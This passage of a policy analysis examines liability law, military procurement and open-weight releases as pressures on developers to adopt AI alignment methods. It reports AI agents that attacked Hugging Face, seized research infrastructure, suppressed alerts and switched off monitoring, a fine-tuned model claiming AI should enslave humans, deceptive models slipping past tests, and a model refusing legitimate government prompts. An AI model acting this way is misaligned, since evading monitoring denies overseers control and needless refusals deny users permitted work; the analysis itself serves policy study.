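### What changed before the suit

OpenAI made its main changes well before California sued. By 26 August it had paused some training, moved staff to security and alignment, and required monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all training and tests where they could use tools. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company called the cost and delay significant.

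The suit can't have caused any of this, but fear of a suit may have. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) records the demand that 15 states made on 3 August, about two weeks before OpenAI said it would slow down. *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026) notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had an obvious reason of its own to slow down, since the same agents had taken control of part of its research infrastructure. In the inequality from the start, S and R probably contributed most to the decision, and L contributed some.

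The changes did not solve the problem. As Bonta points out in his complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

The case may also discourage openness. OpenAI published the estimate that its monitors would have caught the attack, and that estimate now helps California's case. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, say they knew their findings might deter developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary with the same title, that the agreement with OpenAI excluded judging how effective its safeguards were. The outside report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but no evidence of whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

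Existing AI legislation only partly fills the gap. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report when loss of control causes death or injury, and when a model engages in certain kinds of deception outside tests designed to provoke deception. The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody, so the first requirement would not have covered it.

### Europe widens one kind of liability and drops another

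The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, so developers face strict liability for its defects. Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. If a developer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

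These rules would help a victim show that a developer had applied an alignment method badly, because most of the evidence is in the developer's records. However, under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one is on sale. A victim therefore couldn't win simply by pointing to a rival's aligned model, and would have to show that the public was entitled to expect that level of safety. Developers may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when they sold the product. Member states can remove this defence, and it would be harder to use once researchers had a proven way to find such defects.

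The directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under it, and the main model behind the attack was a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees both directives as signs that officials recognise how hard it is for people harmed by AI to prove their cases. Without the AI Liability Directive, companies and others who cannot sue under the product rules still have to rely on national fault laws, which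 differ between countries.

### American bills in both directions

Some American bills would make it easier to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims and attorneys general sue over defective designs. It would settle whether an AI system is a product, which the judge in Garcia's case could decide only provisionally. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 comes closer to Weil's proposals. It would make developers strictly liable when a model injures somebody who wasn't using it, provided that the user neither intended nor could have foreseen the injury and that a human who did the same thing would be liable.

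Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, including that the company's conduct caused the loss.

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from making such laws. One attempt, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation proposed in a budget bill, failed in July 2025 when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that burden AI development, and to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

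The draft bill that Politico published in October 2026, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, would also override some state laws. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

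A federal law that seems to override only state regulation may also block lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal law that stops states from adding "requirements" for approved medical devices also barred patients' claims for damages. A similar clause for AI could remove much of the legal pressure on developers, even if Congress meant only to replace 50 sets of state rules with one.

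### Shields tied to a standard

Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they met certain conditions. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most developed. Under his plan, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers, perhaps once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that earned a certificate could not be sued over customers' misuse of their models unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would remain liable if a model escaped during testing and attacked strangers, so the plan would not have protected OpenAI in a case like Hugging Face's.

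A shield like this could spread a proven method quickly. Suppose a developer expects to pay $200 million a year in misuse claims. The method costs $50 million a year and would save $30 million in accident damages, so liability alone doesn't make it worthwhile. If only developers that use the method get the shield, adopting it saves $230 million a year, far more than the $50 million it costs. Victims of misuse would bear the cost, because they would lose their claims against the developer.

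The same shield can discourage adoption if its standard is out of date. A developer certified under rules that predate the method already has its $200 million of protection, so it again weighs a $50 million cost against a $30 million saving. If the shield also covered accidents, that saving would disappear too, and the developer would gain nothing in court by adopting the method. Ball's decision to leave loss of control outside the shield is important because it preserves the $30 million saving.

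American car makers have benefited from an outdated standard in this way. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Honda argued that the car should have had an airbag. The Supreme Court rejected her claim because federal rules had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices and introduce them gradually. A federal standard can therefore take away the power judges have under *The T.J. Hooper*.

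Some proposed liability shields would require much less of developers than Ball's. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, mainly in return for publishing technical information about the models. A 2026 Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, would protect developers from liability even for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Publishing this information could help buyers and insurers see which developers use a proven method, but a developer could report that it doesn't use the method and still keep its protection.

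Competition between certifiers could also weaken Ball's standards, since developers could choose the most lenient one. His main safeguard is that the government could withdraw a negligent certifier's licence, which would end protection for every developer it had certified. That would give developers some reason to avoid a careless certifier, though officials might hesitate to expose several leading companies to lawsuits at once. Certifiers could also be required to put up capital that they would lose if they certified carelessly.

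A liability shield can avoid keeping developers on an old standard if they must adopt new versions to stay protected. Ohio has done this for cybersecurity since 2018. A business that follows a recognised security framework has a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches, but when the framework is revised, the business must adopt the new version within a year to keep that defence. A year would probably be too long for AI, because developers replace their models so quickly.

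## Whether military and intelligence programmes would adopt alignment unprompted

Courts, insurers and customers have much less influence over an army or an intelligence agency than over a company, so a state programme would adopt a proven alignment method mainly to protect itself from its own AI (S in the inequality T < S + R + L). American documents from 2026 give some idea of how strong that motive is. The Pentagon set out its AI policy in January and then spent much of the year in a dispute with one of its suppliers.

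### Why outside pressure is weak

Sovereign immunity limits lawsuits against a state, and the government contractor defence can give some of that protection to companies that build what the state orders. A state that pays for its own losses also has no insurer to inspect its systems or threaten to withdraw cover. A malfunctioning weapon is most likely to hurt the state's own soldiers, who can't choose another supplier, or foreigners, who have no say in what the state buys.

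Even when somebody can bring a case, courts hesitate to interfere with military decisions. In April 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic while it considered the company's challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. A third party injured by a military AI would probably face at least as much reluctance.

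Secrecy weakens the pressure further. The undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026) describe Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security users. Anthropic can't see what officials ask the model, and it can't shut the model down. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores. These arrangements protect state secrets, but a developer may never learn how its model failed, and neither will the banks and insurers that might have acted on the news.

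Commercial pressure can still affect the military indirectly, because the military buys models from companies that also sell to businesses. If customers and insurers had already made a method standard, the Pentagon would get it with the product. The Pentagon has little power to make a large developer drop the method for everyone else, because its contracts are a small share of the developer's revenue. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, for example, was worth up to $200 million over two years. That is at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But a state can ask for its own version of a model, as the US government did with Claude Gov, or train one itself.

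### Why commanders might want it anyway

The opposing argument is that loss of control, unlike misuse, harms the operator itself. For example, an agency whose AI analyst fabricates intelligence may mislead its own government. On this view, a state would adopt alignment without outside pressure because S alone is larger than the tax.

Suppose a new model is worth $100 million a month to a defence ministry and the alignment method delays it by two months, which costs the ministry $200 million. Suppose also that the method cuts the chance of a failure that does $10 billion of harm from 5% to 1%. It then prevents $400 million of expected harm, which is more than the delay costs, so the ministry should adopt it.

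Either of two changes to the example would reverse that decision. If 60% of the harm would fall on foreign civilians and the ministry ignores their losses, the saving shrinks to $160 million. If the ministry counts all the harm but thinks the risk without the method is only 2%, because the model behaved well in tests, the saving is $100 million. The motive is therefore strongest for failures that officials can foresee and that would hurt their own side.

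Officials could easily underestimate the risk from a deceptive model. Before the Pentagon approves a new version of Claude, evaluators give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and other models. These tests should catch an unreliable model but might miss a deceptive one.

Rivalry also gives each side more to lose by being cautious. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, two teams at the highest level of enmity take full precautions only if the alignment tax falls by at least half. Hostile states are probably closer to that level of enmity than competing companies are, so the alignment tax would have to be lower for two such states to adopt the method willingly than for two companies.

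### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had its own rules for autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023, and one of its stated purposes is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added ethical principles, a page-long flowchart of decisions that officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process. The revision imposed no major new limits on developing such weapons.

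The directive partly supports the optimists. The Pentagon set up a procedure for preventing accidents and kept it for more than a decade, even though no customer or insurer could punish it. But reviewing a weapon before approval is a much smaller burden than accepting a slower or weaker model in every system, so the directive is evidence only that the Pentagon will accept a small burden.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One of the memorandum's aims, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued that officials should use it to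 tighten the directive's definitions.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, Gallego (2026) warned that shortening testing or leaving commanders less room for judgement could put American troops and their allies at risk. Concern for their safety is supposed to make the military careful without prompting, but the senator evidently doubted that this was enough. Congress may also step in, since a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

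With the yearly review, officials could require an alignment method within about a year of its proof, though they could drop the requirement just as quickly. Before that, more than ten years passed between the directive's first version and the 2023 one, and AI changed almost completely in that time.

### What the January strategy rewards

In the Pentagon's AI strategy, a memorandum issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

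That sentence may not show whether the Pentagon would accept an alignment tax, because its meaning is uncertain. Hegseth doesn't define "alignment", and elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that agree with one another. The sentence appears in a paragraph about how quickly the department adopts technology, so he may have meant that offices shouldn't wait until they all agree. He may instead have meant AI that doesn't do quite what its users intend.

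His practical instructions are better evidence. He told officials to get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to faster deployment, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must track each project's deployment speed, use and effect on missions, and the last two will largely decide which projects keep their funding.

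An AI that often failed would presumably score badly for its effect on missions. One with a small chance of a disastrous failure could score well for years, so under the funding rules a project manager has little reason to accept a delay to prevent one. The potential harm is also growing, because one of the strategy's seven leading projects is to develop agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and another would give AI models to three million military and civilian staff.

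The 30-day rule could help spread a proven method if developers apply it while training their commercial models, because fast purchasing would bring it into the military sooner. But the rule could also obstruct the method if auditors need two months to check each military version, because it would leave them too little time. If a developer releases a model every six months, a two-month check would leave the military using an older model a third of the time, compared with a sixth under the 30-day rule.

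The Pentagon has continued to move quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance for setting up a command that Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In his strategy, Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract within 180 days, and to use models without supplier limits on lawful military work. Anthropic had been negotiating over such terms since autumn 2025. It gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

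Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for surveillance of Americans, partly because he thought it was not reliable enough. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet be trusted to conduct such warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. In surveillance, the company feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also objected that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

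At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that many other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it.

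Under Secretary Emil Michael then wrote a four-page justification that reads in places like an argument for better alignment. He warned that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that its behaviour could drift as Anthropic trained it on new data. But he dated the memorandum 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had acted, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

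The Pentagon was therefore willing to keep using Claude if Anthropic gave up its limits on how Claude could be used, and it went on buying equally opaque models from other companies. The dispute is good evidence that a state resists a supplier's control over how it uses AI, but it doesn't show that the state would reject a method for making AI reliable.

### Two rulings on the same exclusion

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results:

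| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Date in 2026 | 27 August | 25 September |
| Law the Pentagon used | A military purchasing law, Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

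The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The judge found no evidence that the company could interfere with a model after delivering it. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so a state may still refuse to buy a model because of its restrictions.

The second ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), matters more for alignment. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain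 risk*).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions made no difference. Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges thought this did not address the problem, because the military would need new versions and each could bring new restrictions. The government's lawyer had similarly told the court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

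The evidence of refusals is weaker than the majority's summary suggests. In California, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited an episode in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, was using Anthropic's commercial model instead of Claude Gov. The model refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. The two limits at the centre of the dispute were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

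Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion and deception, and did not apply to a supplier that openly enforced its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until a court decides otherwise.

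If the ruling survives, a developer that trains its model to follow the developer over the user could be given the same label. R is negative for that part of an alignment method, because the developer may lose sales. The losses could be much larger than the original $200 million agreement. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, since other companies that work for the Pentagon would have to stop using Claude in that work.

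### What a state would keep and what it might remove

An alignment method may have several parts, and the American record suggests that a military would treat them differently:

| Part of the method | Likely choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow orders reliably | Keep | Directive 3000.09 aims to reduce failures |
| Training it to tell its users the truth | Keep | Hegseth wants "objectively truthful" answers |
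| Checking for hidden aims and backdoors | Keep, but run the checks itself | Michael's fear of a "black box" |
| Monitoring the model in use | Keep, but hide the results from the developer | Claude Gov's risk scores |
| Refusals that the developer chooses | Remove or rewrite | "Any lawful use" terms |
| Waiting for outsiders to approve each version | Shorten or waive | The 30-day rule and the board that removes barriers |

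Encouragingly, the first three parts deal with loss of control. Removing the developer's refusals mainly raises the risk of misuse, since a fully obedient model would help an official spy on citizens illegally. An "any lawful use" clause limits what officials may do under the contract, but it doesn't make the model able to recognise an unlawful order or willing to refuse it.

A proven method might remove one obstacle to military use. Amodei objected to lethal autonomous warfare largely because Claude wasn't reliable enough. A method that made it reliable would resolve that objection, but not his objection that surveillance law is out of date.

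It may be hard to remove the refusals and leave the rest of the method intact. According to the appeals court, Anthropic trains Claude on broad principles meant to give it a consistent character, and also blocks particular tasks such as making biological weapons. A state could probably lift a block on one task without much effect on anything else. But if the model's obedience and its refusals both came from the same broad training, changing one might damage the other. Claude Gov offers some reassurance, because it had fewer restrictions and Anthropic heard only praise from government customers for its performance, but customers could be satisfied without noticing a rare or hidden fault.

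The proof would also apply only to the complete method. If an agency altered the method for a secret model, the outside experts who had agreed that the original worked could not tell whether the new version did. The agency would need its own experts with the authority to delay a release, and Hegseth's board can waive that kind of authority unless a statute protects it.

Unlike a market, a state can change its requirements for every supplier at once. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" to all AI contracts, and he could have demanded a proven alignment method in the same way. No supplier would then lose military business to a rival that had not used the method. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require independent audits in their purchasing rules, with especially strong requirements for defence and health. They also want governments to make developers carry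 insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer would then have a reason to care about a military supplier's precautions, even though the state itself has no insurer.

A few officials could decide to adopt an alignment method in a military programme, whereas adoption in a market may depend on thousands of buyers. The officials' successors could reverse the decision as easily, unless Congress had written the requirement into law.

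## Open-weight models, hobbyists and criminals

A government can require every laboratory it funds to use a proven alignment method, but nobody can require the same of everyone who downloads an open-weight model, changes it and passes it on.

### What a release does to each pressure

A developer that sells access to a model can repair or withdraw it, as OpenAI did within days when GPT-4o became too flattering. A developer that publishes the weights can't do this to the copies people have downloaded. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that the developer also loses the ability to monitor use and ban users. If an alignment method turned out to be flawed, a closed developer could replace the model for all its customers at once. People who had downloaded an open model might run the flawed version for years, and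 they have no subscription to cancel if they dislike it.

Lawsuits are weaker too, because a stranger injured by a modified model must first find whoever modified it. That person may have left only a username and may have too little money to pay damages. The original developer can argue that the modification caused the harm. If the developer is abroad, the victim must also persuade a court to hear the case and then collect the money. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. Local courts can reach the company that runs the chatbot, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer shares responsibility. Americans harmed by a Chinese open model would face a similar problem.

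### The European exemption

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the EU's revised product liability law, exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". A student who modifies a model as a hobby and posts it online would normally not be liable under the directive.

The exemption doesn't cover all software that is given away. A company can supply software commercially without charging for it, so Amazon may not qualify when it gives away the weights of Ergo, its new model, while selling access to the same model on its cloud. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial. Many open-weight models may not be open-source software either. The usual definition of open source forbids limits on what people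 use the software for, but Ergo's licence makes users follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy, according to Paul (2026), in *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model built for “real-world work”*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the information about training data that the definition also requires.

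A business that builds a free model into its product is liable for the model's defects, even if the volunteer who made the model is not. A business that substantially changes a model and sells it counts as its manufacturer. If the original developer is outside Europe, victims can claim against the company that imported the product. But a European who downloads a model directly from a foreign website may have no importer to sue.

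The original developer also has a defence if the defect probably arose after it released the product. This could cover cases where somebody else removed the model's safety training, though a victim could argue that the developer should have foreseen the removal. The directive may never apply to this version of Ergo, because Amazon released it on 1 December and a correction published in May 2026 limits the directive to products placed on the market after 8 December.

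### How much people use open models

Open-weight models handle a large share of AI work, but estimates vary widely. Vercel runs a gateway, a service that passes businesses' requests to many different models. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) rose from 11% in April to 36% in July. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) gives 56% for August. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the share on a gateway run by the software company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November.

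The two figures for July differ fivefold, which supports the view in Nathan Lambert's *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026) that all such measurements are "incredibly imprecise". Vercel's figure also counts only four developers, all Chinese, which publish their models' weights but also run the models as a service, so they still have customers. A gateway doesn't count the models that people run on their own computers, where outside pressure is weakest.

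Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models an average of four months behind the best closed ones on a general index of ability since January 2026, and six to seven months behind for cyberattacks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On long simulated attacks, it matched closed models from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

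The true lag may be longer than some of these tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of about four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Some developers may have trained their models to do well on the public questions.

### Models with their safety training removed

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the training to refuse harmful requests, plus 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run. The count covers models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. About 89 new models appeared each month until an automated tool came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

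These counts come from an AI classifier whose results nobody checked against human judgements, and they leave out private copies and some Chinese sites. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. But its list includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer released without safety training, so the total isn't limited to models that had their safety training removed.

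Many of the modified models probably have few users. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications built to work with them, which averaged about seven "stars", a rough sign of interest from other programmers. They classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve good or bad purposes, and the largest group was general chatbots. The counts show that people can easily obtain a model that doesn't refuse requests, but they don't measure how much harm anyone has done with one.

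### How soon could outsiders run a dangerous system?

Ergo gives some idea of what an outsider can now download. In a coding test reported by Amazon (2026), it solved 65% of the tasks. GPT-5.5, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April, solved 55%, and Anthropic's current Opus 5.5 solved 85%. Ergo was much further behind on very long tasks, where it solved 20.5% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 solved 72.6%. An AI would probably need to complete very long tasks to escape human control, so short tests may make open models look closer to being able to escape than they are.

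Few hobbyists could run Ergo at home. Its 1.1 trillion parameters would take up about 550 gigabytes even at half a byte each, while the best gaming graphics cards have about 32 gigabytes of memory. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that Ergo may not be easy to run at first, because Amazon designed it for its own chips. But Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, says Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Mac Studios, which are high-end desktop computers. Scaled by parameter count, Ergo would need about three.

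Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a task costs C today and an outsider can spend B, the wait in years until the outsider can afford it is

t = ln(C / B) / ln 13

A task that costs $1 million today would fit a $10,000 budget in about 22 months and a $1,000 budget in about 32 months. The outsider also has to wait for an open model that can do the task. If open models lag by six months, that lag is the longer wait for tasks that are already cheap, but very expensive tasks would take longer than six months to become affordable.

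Some harmful work is already cheap. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer open model, had used published security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. If the cost fell 13-fold in a year, the same work would then cost about $77.

These dates are rough, because Epoch AI's trend describes benchmark scores and may not hold for the hardest tasks. Some disasters would also require materials or skills that no model supplies. Defenders have time to prepare because they can use the best closed models before attackers get comparable open ones, which AISI gives as one reason the lag matters. A few months may be enough to repair widely used software, but not to replace old equipment in thousands of hospitals.

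### Which models criminals use

Reports from AI companies mostly describe criminals using closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic said a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. In November it said a Chinese state group had used Claude against about 30 targets. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since early 2024.

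Other investigators have found hackers and criminals using open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software, probably from Russian military hackers, that sent requests to a version of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The security company Cato Networks found that one of two criminal chatbots sold under the name WormGPT was based on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other on xAI's closed model Grok.

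These cases are weak evidence that criminals prefer closed models, because Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own records, while nobody watches a model on a private computer. Suppose criminals committed 100 crimes with each kind of model, and investigators discovered 50 of those involving monitored services but only 2 of those involving private copies. Monitored services would then account for 96% of known cases. Even in the Ukrainian case, the software reached Qwen through an outside service, Hugging Face.

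According to the reports, some capable attackers used closed models despite the risk of detection, presumably because those models were better or easier to use. As open models improve, attackers will have less reason to take that risk.

### Companies that give models away

Optimists can reply that the leading open-weight developers are mostly companies with customers. Amazon and Z.ai both sell access to the models they publish, so they lose business if those models act against their users. Once such a company builds a proven method into a model, everyone who downloads it benefits. The company has already paid for the training, so downloaders pay only what the method adds to running costs. An open release could therefore bring aligned models to people whom no court or insurer would reach.

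This reply is fairly strong for loss of control but weak for misuse, as GLM-5.2 illustrates. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open models. Hijacking, in which an outsider takes over a customer's agent, harms the customer. But GLM-5.2 would help users develop cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, failures that mainly threaten people other than the customer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit. One model can't prove a pattern, but these results are what we would expect from a developer that listened mainly to its customers.

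Open-weight developers may also have less money to pay an alignment tax. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only 4% of the revenue. A method with a fixed cost of $50 million a year would take half the revenue of a developer that earned $100 million a year. Some publishers don't depend on revenue from their models. Patience says Meta makes no money directly from Muse Spark Open, so it would lose few sales if customers avoided the model, though its reputation could still suffer.

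### What survives modification

A second reply is that alignment built into the original model may survive the changes most users make. But AISI says people with access to the weights can often easily reverse a model's refusals, and CAISI adds that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those resist trickery. Building refusals into the original model therefore gives little protection against determined misuse.

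Protection against loss of control might last longer than refusals because fewer people want to remove it. Someone who strips out refusals usually wants a more obedient model and has no reason to make it deceive its owner. But if the proven method slowed the model down, some users would try to remove it too.

People who modify an open-weight model might also damage its alignment by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on one narrow coding task. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. At least with current training methods, a small change can have wide effects on a model's behaviour.

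Outsiders who had tested only the original model also could not be sure that the method still worked in the compressed copies that many people run. A careful developer could have auditors test the most common compressed versions and then publish those versions itself. That would help hobbyists who want a reliable model, but nobody could test every later modification.

### Hosts and cloud providers

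The websites that distribute modified models are easy to find, even when the people who modify them are not. Garcia and colleagues found that three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, so removing a few accounts would affect much of the supply. Hosts also influence which models programmers choose. About 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, a service that makes models easy to install, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. If such services listed aligned models first, many hobbyists would probably use them without thinking about it.

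Hosts have done less than they could. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that only 16.5% of the uncensored models on Hugging Face were labelled as unsuitable for some audiences. Removing models also has a limited effect. One of the three busiest accounts, which had published 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face, but Garcia and colleagues say its models persist elsewhere. Hosts can make a modified model harder to find, which may stop a casual user but not a criminal group.

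European victims have little legal recourse against the sites that host models. Under the directive, a platform can be liable if it fails to identify a responsible company within a month, but this rule applies to platforms where consumers buy from traders. It might not cover a site where volunteers share free models.

Cloud providers have more influence over the largest models, which most people can run only on rented computers. These companies have assets, insurers and reputations, and they could require customers to identify themselves and promise not to run models built without the method. They could not easily check that promise without inspecting customers' private work. Their influence also fades as small models improve. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best closed models by a year or less. About 41% of the modified models that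 Garcia and colleagues found were already small enough for laptops and home computers.

Pressure on hosts can also hurt defenders, who would lose access if a host removed every model that will analyse malicious code. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese open model to investigate because commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar models. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it.

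### What a hobbyist wants

The optimists' last reply, and their best argument about loss of control, is that hobbyists and criminals also want an AI that obeys them. If a free model with the proven method works as well as one without it, almost everybody has a reason to choose it.

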